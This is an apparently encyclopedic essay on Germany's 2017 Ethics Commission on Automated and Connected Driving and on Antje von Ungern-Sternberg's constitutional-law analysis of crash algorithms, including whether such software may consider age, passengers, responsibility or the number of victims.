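# Antje von Ungern-Sternberg on Germany's 2017 ethics commission for automated driving

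## The ethics commission and its twenty rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was a panel of fourteen experts whom Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed in 2016 to draw up ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Its report of June 2017 contains twenty rules, a few of which deal with dilemma situations. In these situations, the car can no longer avoid an accident, and its software can only influence who is harmed or killed. The crash algorithm is the part of the software that determines how the car behaves in such a situation.

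Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, a professor of public law at the University of Trier, has written twice about how the law should treat such algorithms. She agrees with the commission's ban on choosing victims by age, sex or other personal features. She is more willing than the commission to allow cars to be programmed to minimize deaths, and she wants the legislature to write the rules.

### Mandate, members and method

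The commission was needed because automated cars could not yet avoid every accident, and somebody had to decide in advance what the software does when a collision is coming. According to BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the transport ministry's English version of the report, cars may one day avoid all accidents, but could not do so in mixed traffic with the technology of 2017. The commission's brief was "to develop the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving", including whether the state may, or perhaps even should, license such vehicles. Accidents were on the agenda from the first meeting, on 30 September 2016, along with the hope of guidelines that programmers could follow, as the Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016) reported.

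Udo Di Fabio, a professor of public law at Bonn and a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. Three other members were also lawyers: the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, the public lawyer Dirk Heckmann and Kay Nehm, a retired federal public prosecutor. The philosopher Matthias Lutz-Bachmann, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge and Anton Losinger, auxiliary bishop of Augsburg, represented philosophy and theology. Armin Grunwald represented technology assessment, and Manfred Broy and Henning Kagermann represented computing and engineering. The members also included Renata Jungo Brüngger and Ulrich Eichhorn, senior managers at Daimler and Volkswagen respectively; August Markl, president of the ADAC, Germany's big motorists' club; and Klaus Müller, head of the federation of consumer organizations. No association of pedestrians or cyclists had a seat, although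 several of the rules concern people outside the car.

The members split the work among five groups. Hilgendorf's group dealt with unavoidable harm, Heckmann's with data, Grunwald's with human-machine interaction, Lutz-Bachmann's with the ethical context beyond road traffic, and Kagermann's with responsibility for software and infrastructure. The full commission met five times in Berlin. At a separate hearing in January 2017, it questioned outside experts, including officials for data protection and IT security, an engineer from the car industry's association, and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on dilemma situations. The members also took test drives in experimental vehicles. The work lasted ten months, according to TUM's interview with Lütge, *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the result in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according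 to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017).

The commission mainly considered the top two levels of automation. At level 4, the driver can hand the entire task to the system under defined conditions of road type, speed and surroundings. At level 5, the car needs no driver on any road. Neither level was available in 2017, as the federal government noted when it passed the report to parliament that August (Bundesregierung 2017). The commission also conceded that no car could yet gather all the information needed to forecast an accident's consequences reliably. It still wrote rules on dilemma situations for these future cars because it expected the technology to develop fast.

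### The rules

The twenty rules cover far more than accidents. The grouping below is by subject and departs from the commission's own order.

| Subject | Rules | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and licensing | 1–4 | Safety for all road users first, then mobility; licences only for systems that reduce harm; public responsibility for approval and monitoring; personal freedom in balance with the freedom and safety of others |
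| Compulsion | 6 | A possible ethical duty to introduce safer systems; doubts about any legal duty to use them |
| Unavoidable accidents | 5, 7, 8, 9 | Prevention first; people before animals and property; limits on programming a choice between lives; no selection by personal features |
| Responsibility and liability | 10, 11 | A shift from the driver to manufacturers, operators and public bodies; product liability, with a duty to keep improving systems after delivery |
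| Information and training | 12, 20 | Public guidelines for programming, with independent review; lessons in using automated systems |
| Networks, security, data | 13–15 | Doubts about central control of all traffic if it allows total surveillance; protection against manipulation; vehicle users' control over their data |
| Driver and machine | 16, 17, 19 | Clarity at every moment about who is in control; no abrupt handover; a safe state that the car can reach without help |
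| Learning systems | 18 | Permissible only where they make driving safer and respect the other rules |

Rule 2 gives people priority over "all other utilitarian considerations". The English is a little misleading, because the word in the German text that the Bundesregierung sent to parliament is *Nützlichkeitserwägungen*, meaning considerations of usefulness. The rule puts keeping people unharmed ahead of convenience, mobility and profit, and takes no position on utilitarianism as a moral theory. Rule 4 describes the view behind this, in which the individual is at the centre of society and the state exists to serve each individual's claims to free development and protection.

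The commission derived its test for licensing from this priority. Automated systems may go on the road only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause, a condition called a positive balance of risks in rule 2. Rule 3 makes the state responsible for approval and monitoring, and allows approval despite risks that no technology can remove, as long as the balance is positive. Grunwald had pressed for such a comparison at the outset. In *Ethics committee on automated driving* (2016), a notice from ITAS, his institute in Karlsruhe, he pointed to the thousands of deaths that ordinary traffic causes in Germany every year and asked that any new form of mobility do better. The BMVI version of the report requires automated functions to be statistically safer than human drivers, but leaves to further discussion how much safer they must be and how to establish this reliably.

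The licensing test, a positive balance of risks, compares only total harm. If a fleet of automated cars halved the number of road deaths but shifted most of the remaining ones onto cyclists, the balance would still be positive. The commission therefore needed further rules on who may bear the remaining harm.

The commission put avoiding accidents before deciding who should bear the harm. Rule 5 requires engineers to design vehicles so that critical situations do not arise. The means it lists include restricting cars to traffic environments they can handle, better sensors and brakes, warning signals for people at risk, and "intelligent" roads. It also calls for defensive, anticipatory driving that spares the more vulnerable road users. The rule defines a dilemma situation as one in which the car must bring about one of two evils "between which there can be no trade-off".

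When prevention fails, rule 7 gives human life the highest priority. It requires the software to accept damage to animals or property if this can spare people injury. The commission recognized that the rule could still lead to people being harmed, since a car that hits an object to spare a pedestrian might rupture a road tanker or bring down a large city's power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because it judged that engineers could implement it and that it offered the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases.

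Rule 9 covers conflicts between people. It forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims (*Aufrechnung*), that is, justifying the death of one person by the rescue of others. It allows, however, that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." Those who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved parties. The commission did not fully agree on how software could reduce the number of victims without setting some against others.

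Rule 8 is the most reserved of the group. Under it, a decision between one life and another depends on the particular situation and on the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so no general standard can capture it and no program can settle it beyond ethical doubt. Oddly, the commission laid down rule 7 despite much the same objection, that an abstract rule will not fit every case. The difference must lie in what is at stake. For decisions between lives, the commission asked only that an independent public agency collect and evaluate experience with accidents. Hermann Winner, an automotive engineer at Darmstadt, remarked in the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017) that programmers could take hardly any concrete instructions from such rules, citing rule 8 as his example, though he noted that the report at least allows programming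 to reduce the number of injuries.

### Von Ungern-Sternberg's two texts

Von Ungern-Sternberg came to the subject as a constitutional and international lawyer. According to the University of Trier's *Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dr. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg* (2024), she has held her chair in public law since March 2017 and has been a director of the Institute for Law and Digitalization since January 2019. From 2006 to 2008 she was a research assistant to Judge Di Fabio at the Federal Constitutional Court.

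Her first text, *Autonomous Driving* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2017), is a chapter in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. Drawing on German, American and international human rights law, she asks whether the law permits machines to make decisions, how software can comply with traffic law, and what a car should do when every option is fatal. Her definition of an autonomous car starts at level 3, where a human must still be ready to take over, one level below the commission's main focus. (The chapter's reprint gives 2017 as its year of publication, but the University of Trier's *Publikationsverzeichnis Prof. Dr. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg* (2025) lists 2018.) Her second text, *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?"; von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019), is a seven-page article in the law journal *Bonner Rechtsjournal*. In it she considers only the fatal choices and measures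 them against German fundamental rights, above all human dignity.

Both texts mention the commission only in passing. The chapter does so in three footnotes. One gives, with an exclamation mark, the commission's view that greater safety alone could not justify a ban on human driving. Another calls its findings on numbers of victims "rather cryptic", and the third cites the last sentence of rule 9 as an example of the view that third parties should not bear the burden of autonomous driving. In the article, one footnote refers to rule 6 and another records agreement on personal features. One passage in the main text quotes the report on minimizing the number of victims and mentions the disagreement behind it.

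She says nothing else about the commission in the two texts. She does not mention rule 8, although much of her argument bears on it, and she is answering other lawyers when she discusses whether a car may favour its own passengers. On such points, any agreement or conflict between her and the commission is inferred by comparing her arguments with its report. The comparison is reasonable because both address the same problem under the same constitution, but it is an interpretation, and she might have put things differently if she had addressed the report directly.

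### The switchman and the constitution

Both sides start from a case that the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel published in 1951. A goods wagon breaks loose on a mountain line and races towards a passenger train standing in a station, where it would kill many people. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. The case resembles the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In that problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone steers it onto another track, where it will kill one.

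Welzel's answer rests on a distinction in German criminal law between whether an act was unlawful and whether the person who did it is to blame. The switchman kills unlawfully, but in Welzel's view he should be excused, and so go unpunished, even though no statute provides for this excuse. Von Ungern-Sternberg recalls that Welzel was arguing for the acquittal of doctors who had taken part in the Nazi "euthanasia" programme and who claimed after the war that by selecting some patients they had saved many others. German lawyers have since largely accepted that such an excuse exists. They still dispute whether the switchman can rely on it. Under the view that probably prevails he cannot, because the workers on the siding were in no danger until he acted. The English-language literature that shaped the trolley debate is more lenient, treating the diversion as permissible or even a duty.

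Three constitutional concepts are relevant here. Human dignity, which Article 1(1) of the Basic Law guarantees, forbids treating a person as a mere means or as worth less than others. Unusually, the state may not weigh it against competing interests, however important they are. The state may, however, restrict the right to life, which Article 2(2) protects, if it can justify doing so. For instance, police may shoot an attacker as a last resort to save a victim, but von Ungern-Sternberg stresses that the burden of justification is especially heavy when the state kills deliberately.

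Both guarantees primarily bind the state, but private companies write the crash algorithms. The third concept, the duty to protect, largely closes this gap by requiring the state to protect life and dignity against harm by private parties. The state generally has wide discretion over how it does so. If a law on crash algorithms counts as killing by the state, hardly anything could justify it, whereas parliament has considerable choice if the law counts as protecting road users.

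The switchman and the software also differ in when the decision is made and judged. A court judges a human driver after the event, when it knows who died, what the driver could see and how little time there was. Rule 8 relies on this. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn such a judgement, made in hindsight and with regard to special circumstances, into a general instruction for a machine. A programmer works long before any accident, under no pressure, and does not know the victims. The programmer also has to work with probabilities, whereas the outcomes in the switchman case are certain. In von Ungern-Sternberg's example, the software would compare the risk to each of three pedestrians in the car's lane with the risk to one on the pavement, who faces an 85 percent chance of injury and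 a 55 percent chance of death. The commission saw these differences as a reason for restraint. Von Ungern-Sternberg draws the opposite conclusion in her chapter, arguing that the law can for the first time regulate the decision beforehand because it is now made before the accident.

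## Which criteria may decide a fatal choice

### Rule 8 and the limits of programming

Before choosing criteria for fatal choices, people have to decide whether software should make those choices at all. Rule 8 records the commission's doubts, and section 1.3 of the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) explains them with an example. An automated car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could drive over the cliff and die, or stay on the road and risk killing the children. In the automated car, a programmer or a self-learning system makes that decision.

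The commission had two objections to this. The first is that a general rule misses details a driver on the spot might notice, such as which way a child is about to run. The second would remain even if the programmer knew everything. The programmer might well choose what most people consider right, but someone other than the person in the car would still decide whether that person lives or dies. Starting from Kant's view that moral self-determination is the basis of a rational life, the commission concluded that people whose cars make such decisions for them are no longer autonomous but "heteronomous", meaning ruled by someone else. It also saw a danger of paternalism if the state prescribed the program.

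The objection from self-determination is the more serious of the two, because it would remain even with better sensors. But it is really only convincing when the death at issue is the driver's own. Whether a driver or a programmer decides, the children have no say. A rule that protects them is not paternalistic either, since paternalism means restricting people for their own good.

It is also unclear what the alternative would be. A car without instructions for such a case will still brake, swerve or carry on because of code somebody wrote. In *Unfallalgorithmen*, a philosophical study of crash algorithms, Schäffner (2024) argues that ordinary driving poses a milder form of the same problem. In an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, a car drives through a narrow alley between a group of people on the left and one person on the right. Any position it takes shifts risk from one side to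 the other.

Schäffner reads rule 8 narrowly, as rejecting simple standing orders such as "always brake" or "always swerve" but leaving room for programs whose designers have weighed the options and can defend their choice. The wording only partly supports this reading. The commission wrote that nobody can program such decisions to be "ethically unquestionable", which is far from a ban, and rule 9 even allows some general programming to reduce injuries. But the commission also denied in rule 8 that technical systems could "replace or anticipate" the decision of a responsible driver, and a carefully reasoned program anticipates that decision just as much as a crude one. Most likely the commission was warning against claims to moral certainty and did not want to commit itself further.

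Von Ungern-Sternberg answers a harsher version of the objection, which lawyers have raised against autonomous weapons. They argue that an algorithm that decides over life and death turns people into items in a calculation and so violates their dignity. She replies that the law has long distributed risks of death in advance. In her chapter, she mentions compulsory vaccination, which carries an extremely small risk of death, the rules for allocating donor organs, and the US draft lottery for the Vietnam War. In her article, she adds police use of lethal force. By her account, legal systems treat none of these as a violation of dignity.

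Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks some fatal choices are acceptable because of the principles behind them. A lottery treats everyone equally, a waiting list for organs takes account of medical need, and the police may shoot a hostage-taker because that person is responsible for the danger. Society also accepted the dangers of road traffic long ago for the sake of its benefits. If automated cars make traffic safer, she thinks, the case for accepting the remaining risk gets stronger. Dignity therefore limits the criteria an algorithm may use but doesn't forbid using an algorithm.

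Her examples do not match a crash exactly. A patient who never receives a liver dies of the disease, whereas a car that swerves onto the pavement kills someone who was safe until then. Vaccination and the draft come closer because they expose healthy people to danger, but nobody chooses which individual dies. The examples are enough to rule out a general ban on deciding such matters in advance, but not to establish which criteria suit a car.

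### Personal features

Von Ungern-Sternberg and the commission both exclude personal features as a criterion. For von Ungern-Sternberg, this follows from the equal worth of every life. She considers a car that will kill either a child crossing the road or an adult at the roadside. She thinks race, religion and sex are ruled out without discussion, particularly given Germany's Nazi past. Age is harder because the state and private firms often use it legitimately, for example to set a voting age or price life insurance. But these rules concern maturity or the likelihood of a claim, and do not rank lives. A voter of 18 will live with political decisions far longer than a voter of 88, yet each has one vote. German courts do not punish the killing of a young person more severely than the killing of an old one.

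Von Ungern-Sternberg holds that the ban also binds manufacturers, because human dignity has effects between private parties. The ban does not settle whether a human driver who swerves away from a child and kills an adult deserves punishment.

Her view of personal features is at odds with the Moral Machine, an online survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024), visitors to the survey's website saw 13 unavoidable accidents, each with two possible outcomes, and chose what the car should do. The researchers varied nine factors, including the age, sex and number of the victims, and collected almost 40 million judgements from 233 countries and territories. Respondents strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker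 in a group of Far Eastern and Islamic countries and stronger in a group of mainly Central and South American countries.

According to von Ungern-Sternberg, the survey's organizers concluded that cars should follow respondents' preference for saving children. She replies that fundamental rights rule this out, even if most respondents want it. The survey would be a weak basis for law in any case, because its participants were volunteers who could take part as often as they liked, and they judged accidents whose outcomes were certain.

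In 2017 von Ungern-Sternberg concluded that if the car may not consider who the people are, it must choose with a random generator. This gives everyone the same risk of death, and a computer can randomize more accurately than the Vietnam draft lottery, where officials allegedly did not mix the capsules properly. By 2019 she considered the random generator only one of several criteria that the constitution permits the legislature to use but does not require. Others are the number of victims, breaches of duty and zones of risk.

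The change is smaller than it looks, because in the chapter the legislature could already modify the lottery by these other criteria. The later version is still the better argument, because a ban on personal features gives no reason to prefer chance over other criteria that ignore age and sex, such as a rule that a car must stay in its lane.

The commission's rules don't mention a lottery. A lottery would be compatible with rule 9 only where both potential victims have the same status, because it could otherwise send the car into an uninvolved pedestrian.

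### Forecasts of injury by age and sex

The agreement on personal features is less complete than it seems, because crash software has to estimate how badly a collision would hurt each person, and that depends partly on age and sex. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites figures from Leonard Evans for collisions between two drivers. A woman is 28 percent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old.

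In her chapter she only noted that cars would soon be able to recognize such factors. In the article she argues that software that ignored age and sex would leave out relevant information, to the detriment of women and older people. If it takes them into account, it will often decide against men and the young, because they are likely to suffer less harm. She accepts this result because the law ranks life and health above property, so crash algorithms must above all avoid deaths and serious injuries, which requires predicting who is likely to be hurt worst. She therefore considers using age and sex at this stage a justified form of statistical discrimination.

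An invented example shows how much is at stake. A car is bound to hit one of two pedestrians, aged 20 and 70. Suppose that the impact would kill the younger one with a probability of 20 percent and, using Evans's ratio, the older one with a probability of 60 percent. This is only an illustration, since the ratio comes from drivers and the 20 percent is made up. In 100 such accidents, the expected deaths would be:

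| Method | Younger pedestrians killed | Older pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uses age, so the car always hits the younger pedestrian | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Random choice | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Using age as a criterion halves the number of deaths, which is a strong argument for it. But it also doubles the risk to the younger pedestrians, because the car now hits them every time on account of their age.

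Whether rule 9 forbids this depends on how one reads it. It could ban only ranking people by their worth, which a forecast of injuries does not do. The German text gives this reading some support because it prohibits any *Qualifizierung* by personal features, and that word can mean rating people as well as distinguishing between them. In explaining the rule, the commission mentions probability forecasts but does not address whether they may use age.

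The wider reading is more natural, though. The ban is strict and applies to any distinction, and its examples include physical constitution, which in a crash largely means how easily someone gets hurt. The German federal government's summary of the report for parliament interpreted the rule as forbidding software to differentiate by age or sex. The commission also only accepted programs that reduce casualties if they lower every road user's risk equally, and the age-based program in the example does not. On this reading, von Ungern-Sternberg permits something that rule 9 prohibits, even though she cites the rule in support of her view.

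She suggests a limit, which is that the law could define corridors within which two risks count as equal. She asks whether it should matter if a man's and a woman's risk of fatal injury differ by 10, 25 or 50 percent. A corridor of 30 percent would make the difference between men and women in Evans's figures irrelevant, but the threefold difference by age would still count.

### Passengers

Often one of the two people in danger is sitting in the car. The Ethics Commission held that the law cannot require a car's user to give up his or her own life out of solidarity, so self-protection does not automatically rank below the protection of others. It then repeated rule 9's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people, without explaining how the two statements fit together. Perhaps the car need not drive off a cliff to save people in its path, but must not swerve into a bystander to save its passenger.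 That reading would make the statements consistent, but the car on the hillside road would then be allowed to hit the children.

Von Ungern-Sternberg gives the passenger no priority. In one of her examples, a lorry has strayed from its lane and is about to hit an automated car head-on. The car could swerve to the roadside, where it would kill a passer-by. Some lawyers would allow this because they think the law must let people choose their own survival. She concedes that criminal law may excuse such a choice, as in the ancient case of the shipwrecked sailor who pushes another off a plank that can carry only one. But the passenger of an automated car makes no such choice, because the driving and the crash decision are both automated. The passenger has no more influence over the accident than someone on a train or a plane. The only criterion left is the equal right to life, which favours neither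 person.

The comparison with a train explains why the sailor's excuse does not apply to software. It is less convincing as a complete answer to the commission, which stressed that only the car user's role is fixed in advance. A program that sacrifices passengers always harms the car's users, while a program that chooses between pedestrians could harm anyone. But passengers also walk and cycle, and a rule of equal treatment protects them when they do.

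In the lorry case, the commission's position may be worse for the passenger than hers. If the passer-by counts as uninvolved, rule 9 forbids the car to swerve. Under her approach, the legislature could leave the choice to a random generator, which would give the passenger an even chance.

Equal treatment may deter buyers. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites research by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who published six online surveys in *Science* in 2016. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, read short scenarios in which between 1 and 100 pedestrians suddenly appear in front of a car carrying one or two people. The car can either kill the pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. As Krügel summarizes the results, the more pedestrians the car could save, the more participants approved of sacrificing the passengers. They did so even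 when they imagined themselves or a relative on board, though much less strongly. But they were much less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them.

In a later study, Krügel and Matthias Uhl asked a representative online sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Moving the car closer to one of them raised the probability of hitting that one. Across 29 traffic situations, participants kept the car further away from the vehicle with more people in it, and imagining themselves in the self-driving car made no difference. People may be less selfish about small risks than about certain death. But the task was about where a car should drive, not which car to buy, so the results don't contradict the earlier finding on purchases.

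Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks that when one life must be weighed against another, favoring passengers could not be justified even if it improved acceptance of automated driving. She is less definite about accidents that threaten only health or property, which she considers far more relevant in practice.

### Uninvolved parties and zones of risk

Much therefore depends on who counts as uninvolved, which the commission's rules do not define. A pedestrian on the pavement presumably counts, but a cyclist on the road or a pedestrian on a crossing might or might not. The English translation adds to the confusion because its section on passengers uses "innocent parties" for *Unbeteiligte*, the same German word as in rule 9. But someone who runs across the road at a red light is not innocent, yet may well be uninvolved in creating the risks of motor traffic.

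Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks the legislature has to define the category. She observes that even in the trolley problem, deciding who is in danger from the trolley is a legal judgement. Those in danger could be only the people on the track ahead, anyone on the tracks, or also bystanders whom a derailed trolley might reach. For cars, she distinguishes four zones, each of which would lead to a different limit on what the car may do in a life-and-death situation.

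| Who bears the risk | Limit on the car | Could it target a pedestrian on the pavement? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone within the car's reach, even on private premises | None | Yes |
| All road users, including those on pavements and cycle lanes | It must stay within public traffic areas | Yes |
| Everyone on the road itself | It must stay on the road | No |
| Only people in the car's own lane | It must stay in its lane | No |

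In her view, such a rule does not weigh lives against each other. It distributes the risks of traffic, as other traffic rules do.

Von Ungern-Sternberg considers whether fairness could determine where to set the limit. One could argue that cars should never target pedestrians or cyclists, because only motor vehicles create the danger and only their occupants enjoy this fast and convenient form of travel. But one could also argue that all of society causes and benefits from road traffic, because everyone depends on it for goods and services. She finds predictability a more convincing reason for a limit. If a car never leaves its lane, or at least never leaves the road, manufacturers and other road users know what to expect and can act accordingly. She compares this to rails, which confine a train to its track.

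A car that has to stay in its lane gives up options that might save lives. It will kill several people there even when there is only one person in the next lane. The rule also puts the risk on everyone who has to cross a road, including children too young to know about it. But it avoids much of what troubled the commission in rule 8, since the car does not need to compare victims or assess a complicated situation.

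An argument from driving physics supports the same conclusion. Davnall (2020), whose proposal Schäffner discusses, recommends that a car always brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane, because swerving weakens the braking and may send the car into a skid. Schäffner objects that this is plausible only for simple accidents in town with a single slow car. On faster roads, hard braking can cause a serious rear-end collision, and snow or rain changes the braking distance. More fundamentally, Schäffner thinks that physics cannot settle an ethical question.

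If Schäffner is right about rule 8, a lane rule would be one of the simple standing orders that the commission rejected. That reading seems too strict, because a legislature that chose the rule for its predictability would have weighed the alternatives first, as Schäffner asks programmers to do.

### Responsibility

A legislature could also take account of how people behaved, for example by letting a car hit a careless jaywalker rather than another pedestrian. Von Ungern-Sternberg sees some merit in this, because it would encourage responsible behavior and because distinctions by conduct are less suspect under equality law than distinctions by personal features. She also cites the Federal Constitutional Court, which accepted that the state may act against a plane carrying only terrorists because they are responsible for the danger they create. She reasons that if responsibility can justify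 even lethal force, crash algorithms may also take it into account.

That is a big step. The state kills a terrorist to end a threat to other people, but a jaywalker may threaten no one and would normally face a small fine.

Her own doubts are mainly practical. Often nobody knows who is responsible for an accident until afterwards. The cause may be a technical fault, or a child whom the law does not hold responsible. The car also cannot always hit only the responsible person. If a bus driver falls asleep and the bus drifts into the oncoming lane, a car that crashes into it endangers the passengers as well as the driver. In her article she adds that the car may not be able to recognize a breach of duty in time or attribute it to the right person. She leaves it to the legislature to examine whether and how far the criterion would work.

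## Whether cars may be programmed to minimize deaths

Choosing by the number of victims avoids the objections to choosing by age, sex or conduct, because a car can count people without judging who they are or what they have done. But it raises another objection, because software that steers towards one person to save three others sacrifices that person for them. The commission and von Ungern-Sternberg disagree more about this criterion than about any other, and both measure their answers against a court judgment about hijacked planes.

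### The Aviation Security Act judgment

The Aviation Security Act of January 2005 was Germany's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in Frankfurt in January 2003. An armed man had hijacked a small plane and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank unless he got a phone call to the United States. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed after getting the call. Section 14(3) of the Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if they had to assume that someone would use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. They first had to try to warn and divert the plane, and only the defence minister or a deputy could order them to shoot it down.

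Six people who often flew challenged this power, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void for two reasons. First, the Basic Law does not let the armed forces use military weapons in response to a disaster, so the federal parliament could not pass such a law. Second, shooting down the plane would violate the right to life of the innocent people on board, in conjunction with their dignity. Von Ungern-Sternberg quotes the court's objection to "their killing being used as a means to save others", which the court said turns them into objects and takes away their rights. The court also held that dignity does not depend on how long someone can still expect to live, which matters because the passengers of such a plane would probably have died anyway.

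The court's objection based on dignity did not apply to shooting down an unmanned plane or one carrying only the attackers. Von Ungern-Sternberg infers that when the state itself kills someone, only that person's responsibility can justify the killing, not the idea of the lesser evil.

She has doubts about the judgment, though. In her chapter, she finds it understandable as a call for caution, since it is hard to establish whether hijackers are about to crash a plane (the man in Frankfurt did not). But she finds it less convincing to forbid minimizing deaths when one group cannot be saved. In her article, she suspects that numbers influenced the court after all. The police are still allowed to shoot a hostage-taker, even though the shot can hit someone who is not criminally responsible or harm bystanders. She thinks this may be because such a shot typically kills only one attacker or a few.

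### Section 1.6 of the commission's report

The commission advised lawmakers to observe the judgment but noted that it is controversial in both constitutional law and ethics. In section 1.6 of the BMVI version of the report, it counted the ban on sacrificing innocent people among the rare absolute prohibitions, which hold whatever the consequences. Its other example was the ban on torturing people in state custody.

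The commission then argued that programming a car in advance is different, because nobody knows whom the software will hurt when programmers write it. Minimizing the number of victims could therefore be compatible with human dignity if the program "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Such a program would have been in the interest even of the people it later kills, as long as nobody could yet tell who they were. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk of infection for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

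The commission took back much of this in the next paragraph of its report. It refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classified every killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong, called the individual "sacrosanct", and rejected any duty to sacrifice oneself for others, even if nothing else could save them.

The commission then made a possible exception. If several lives are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible, it may be reasonable (in German *vertretbar*, which is closer to "defensible") to demand the action that leads to the fewest deaths. The members could not conclude this discussion satisfactorily or agree on every point, and they recommended further study.

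Rule 9 summarizes this as a ban on offsetting victims and a cautious permission for general programming. It omits the condition of equal risk reduction and the exception for people already in danger, so a programmer who read only the rule could not tell when the permission applies.

In its summary for parliament, the German government treated the ban as a condition of the permission, so that software may reduce the number of injuries only if it does not offset victims against one another or sacrifice uninvolved parties. This reading makes rule 9 consistent, but it permits little more than better braking and other measures that put nobody in additional danger. It also fits poorly with section 1.6, where the commission expressly included programs that aim for the fewest possible deaths and wrote about the interests of "those sacrificed".

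The commission's remarks on liability suggest another way to reconcile the two. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimize such risks. Perhaps, then, a manufacturer may install a program that minimizes deaths, although each death it causes is still a wrong. The comparison is flawed, however, because the airbag kills by malfunctioning, while a program that steers into one person to save three does what its designers intended.

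### Von Ungern-Sternberg's case for counting

In 2017, von Ungern-Sternberg concluded that the state "may (but need not)" order cars to minimize deaths. She held the same view in 2019 but used the commission's report differently. In the footnote where she called its findings "rather cryptic", she wrote that the commission condemned sacrificing one person to save several others but accepted minimizing deaths among people in imminent danger.

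In her 2019 article, she moved her discussion of the commission into the main text and cited it in support of her own view. She noted that its members had disagreed on this question but had at least been willing to write the sentence about equal risk reduction, which she quoted in full. She did not mention the commission's refusal to offset victims, which follows in the next paragraph of the report. Her footnote cites rule 9, which contains the ban on offsetting victims, but a reader who did not look it up would think the commission more willing to count victims than it was. Only her presentation had changed, since the report and her conclusion were the same as before. Her earlier summary is also incomplete, because it leaves out the condition of equal risk reduction.

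In the article's example, a car is heading for four pedestrians who are crossing the road, and could swerve onto the pavement, where it would very probably kill one person. Her main argument is that a law requiring the car to swerve would distribute the risks of automated driving so as to protect as many lives as possible, and so carry out the state's duty to protect. In her view, this does not take life in the way the Aviation Security Act did. In the chapter, she compares such a law to traffic laws and car safety standards.

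She also sees no violation of dignity, because trying to save as many people as possible respects everyone's equal right to life, and the rule does not systematically favour any group. Chance determines whether someone belongs to the larger or the smaller group of potential victims.

She adds that the number of victims already matters elsewhere in the law. Courts punish killing several people more severely than killing one. After a disaster, doctors try to save as many people as they can and prioritize patients by their chances of survival. In war, the legality of an attack depends partly on how many civilians it is likely to kill.

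These examples show that numbers sometimes matter in German law, but some support the swerve more than others. A longer sentence for killing five people does not mean that anyone may kill one person to save five. A doctor who treats other patients first leaves someone without help but does not attack that person. The law of war comes closest because it permits some bystander deaths, but it applies in armed conflict and uses numbers to limit what an attacker may do.

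Von Ungern-Sternberg also objects to the idea that, when in doubt, one should let events take their course. She finds this idea both in the judgment and among criminal lawyers. She argues that letting the car drive on is also a decision, and that the four pedestrians bear the consequences. Modern societies do not normally accept misfortune as fate when politics or technology can overcome it. This seems right, but it shows only that both courses need a justification. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to rescue can accept her argument and still hold that the car should not swerve onto the pavement.

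She is just as firm that the state does not have to adopt the rule, because it has wide discretion in how it fulfils its duty to protect. She also finds it hard to imagine self-driving cars having to choose between, say, one death and a hundred, where the case for minimizing deaths would be clear.

### Everyone's interest in advance

The commission's condition of equal risk reduction closely resembles an argument by the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. As von Ungern-Sternberg describes it, they start from the premise that a moral decision must respect the interests of everyone involved. Judged before any accident, a program that minimizes deaths respects everyone's interests because it lowers each person's chance of becoming a victim. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin conclude that even people who judge acts by rules rather than consequences can accept such a program.

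In 2017 von Ungern-Sternberg doubted that cars may be programmed to minimize deaths. She agreed that one may judge a decision made in advance differently from one made in an emergency, but thought this difference alone could not overcome strict moral rules. Her own example was the ban on torture. If torturing suspected bombers lowered everyone's risk of dying in an attack equally, torture would be in everyone's interest in advance, but the ban would still apply.

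In 2019 von Ungern-Sternberg used the argument to support her view, without repeating the doubt, and also cited the commission. These two supports are probably not independent, since Nida-Rümelin had spoken at the commission's hearing and its report lists the philosophers' article in a footnote.

A constructed example shows when the argument works. A car is about to hit either a group of three people or a fourth person standing alone, and it will kill everyone it hits. Suppose each of the four is equally likely to be the one standing alone. If the car chooses at random between the two sides, each person's risk of being killed is 1/2. If it minimizes deaths, it always hits the lone person, so each person's risk is 1/4.

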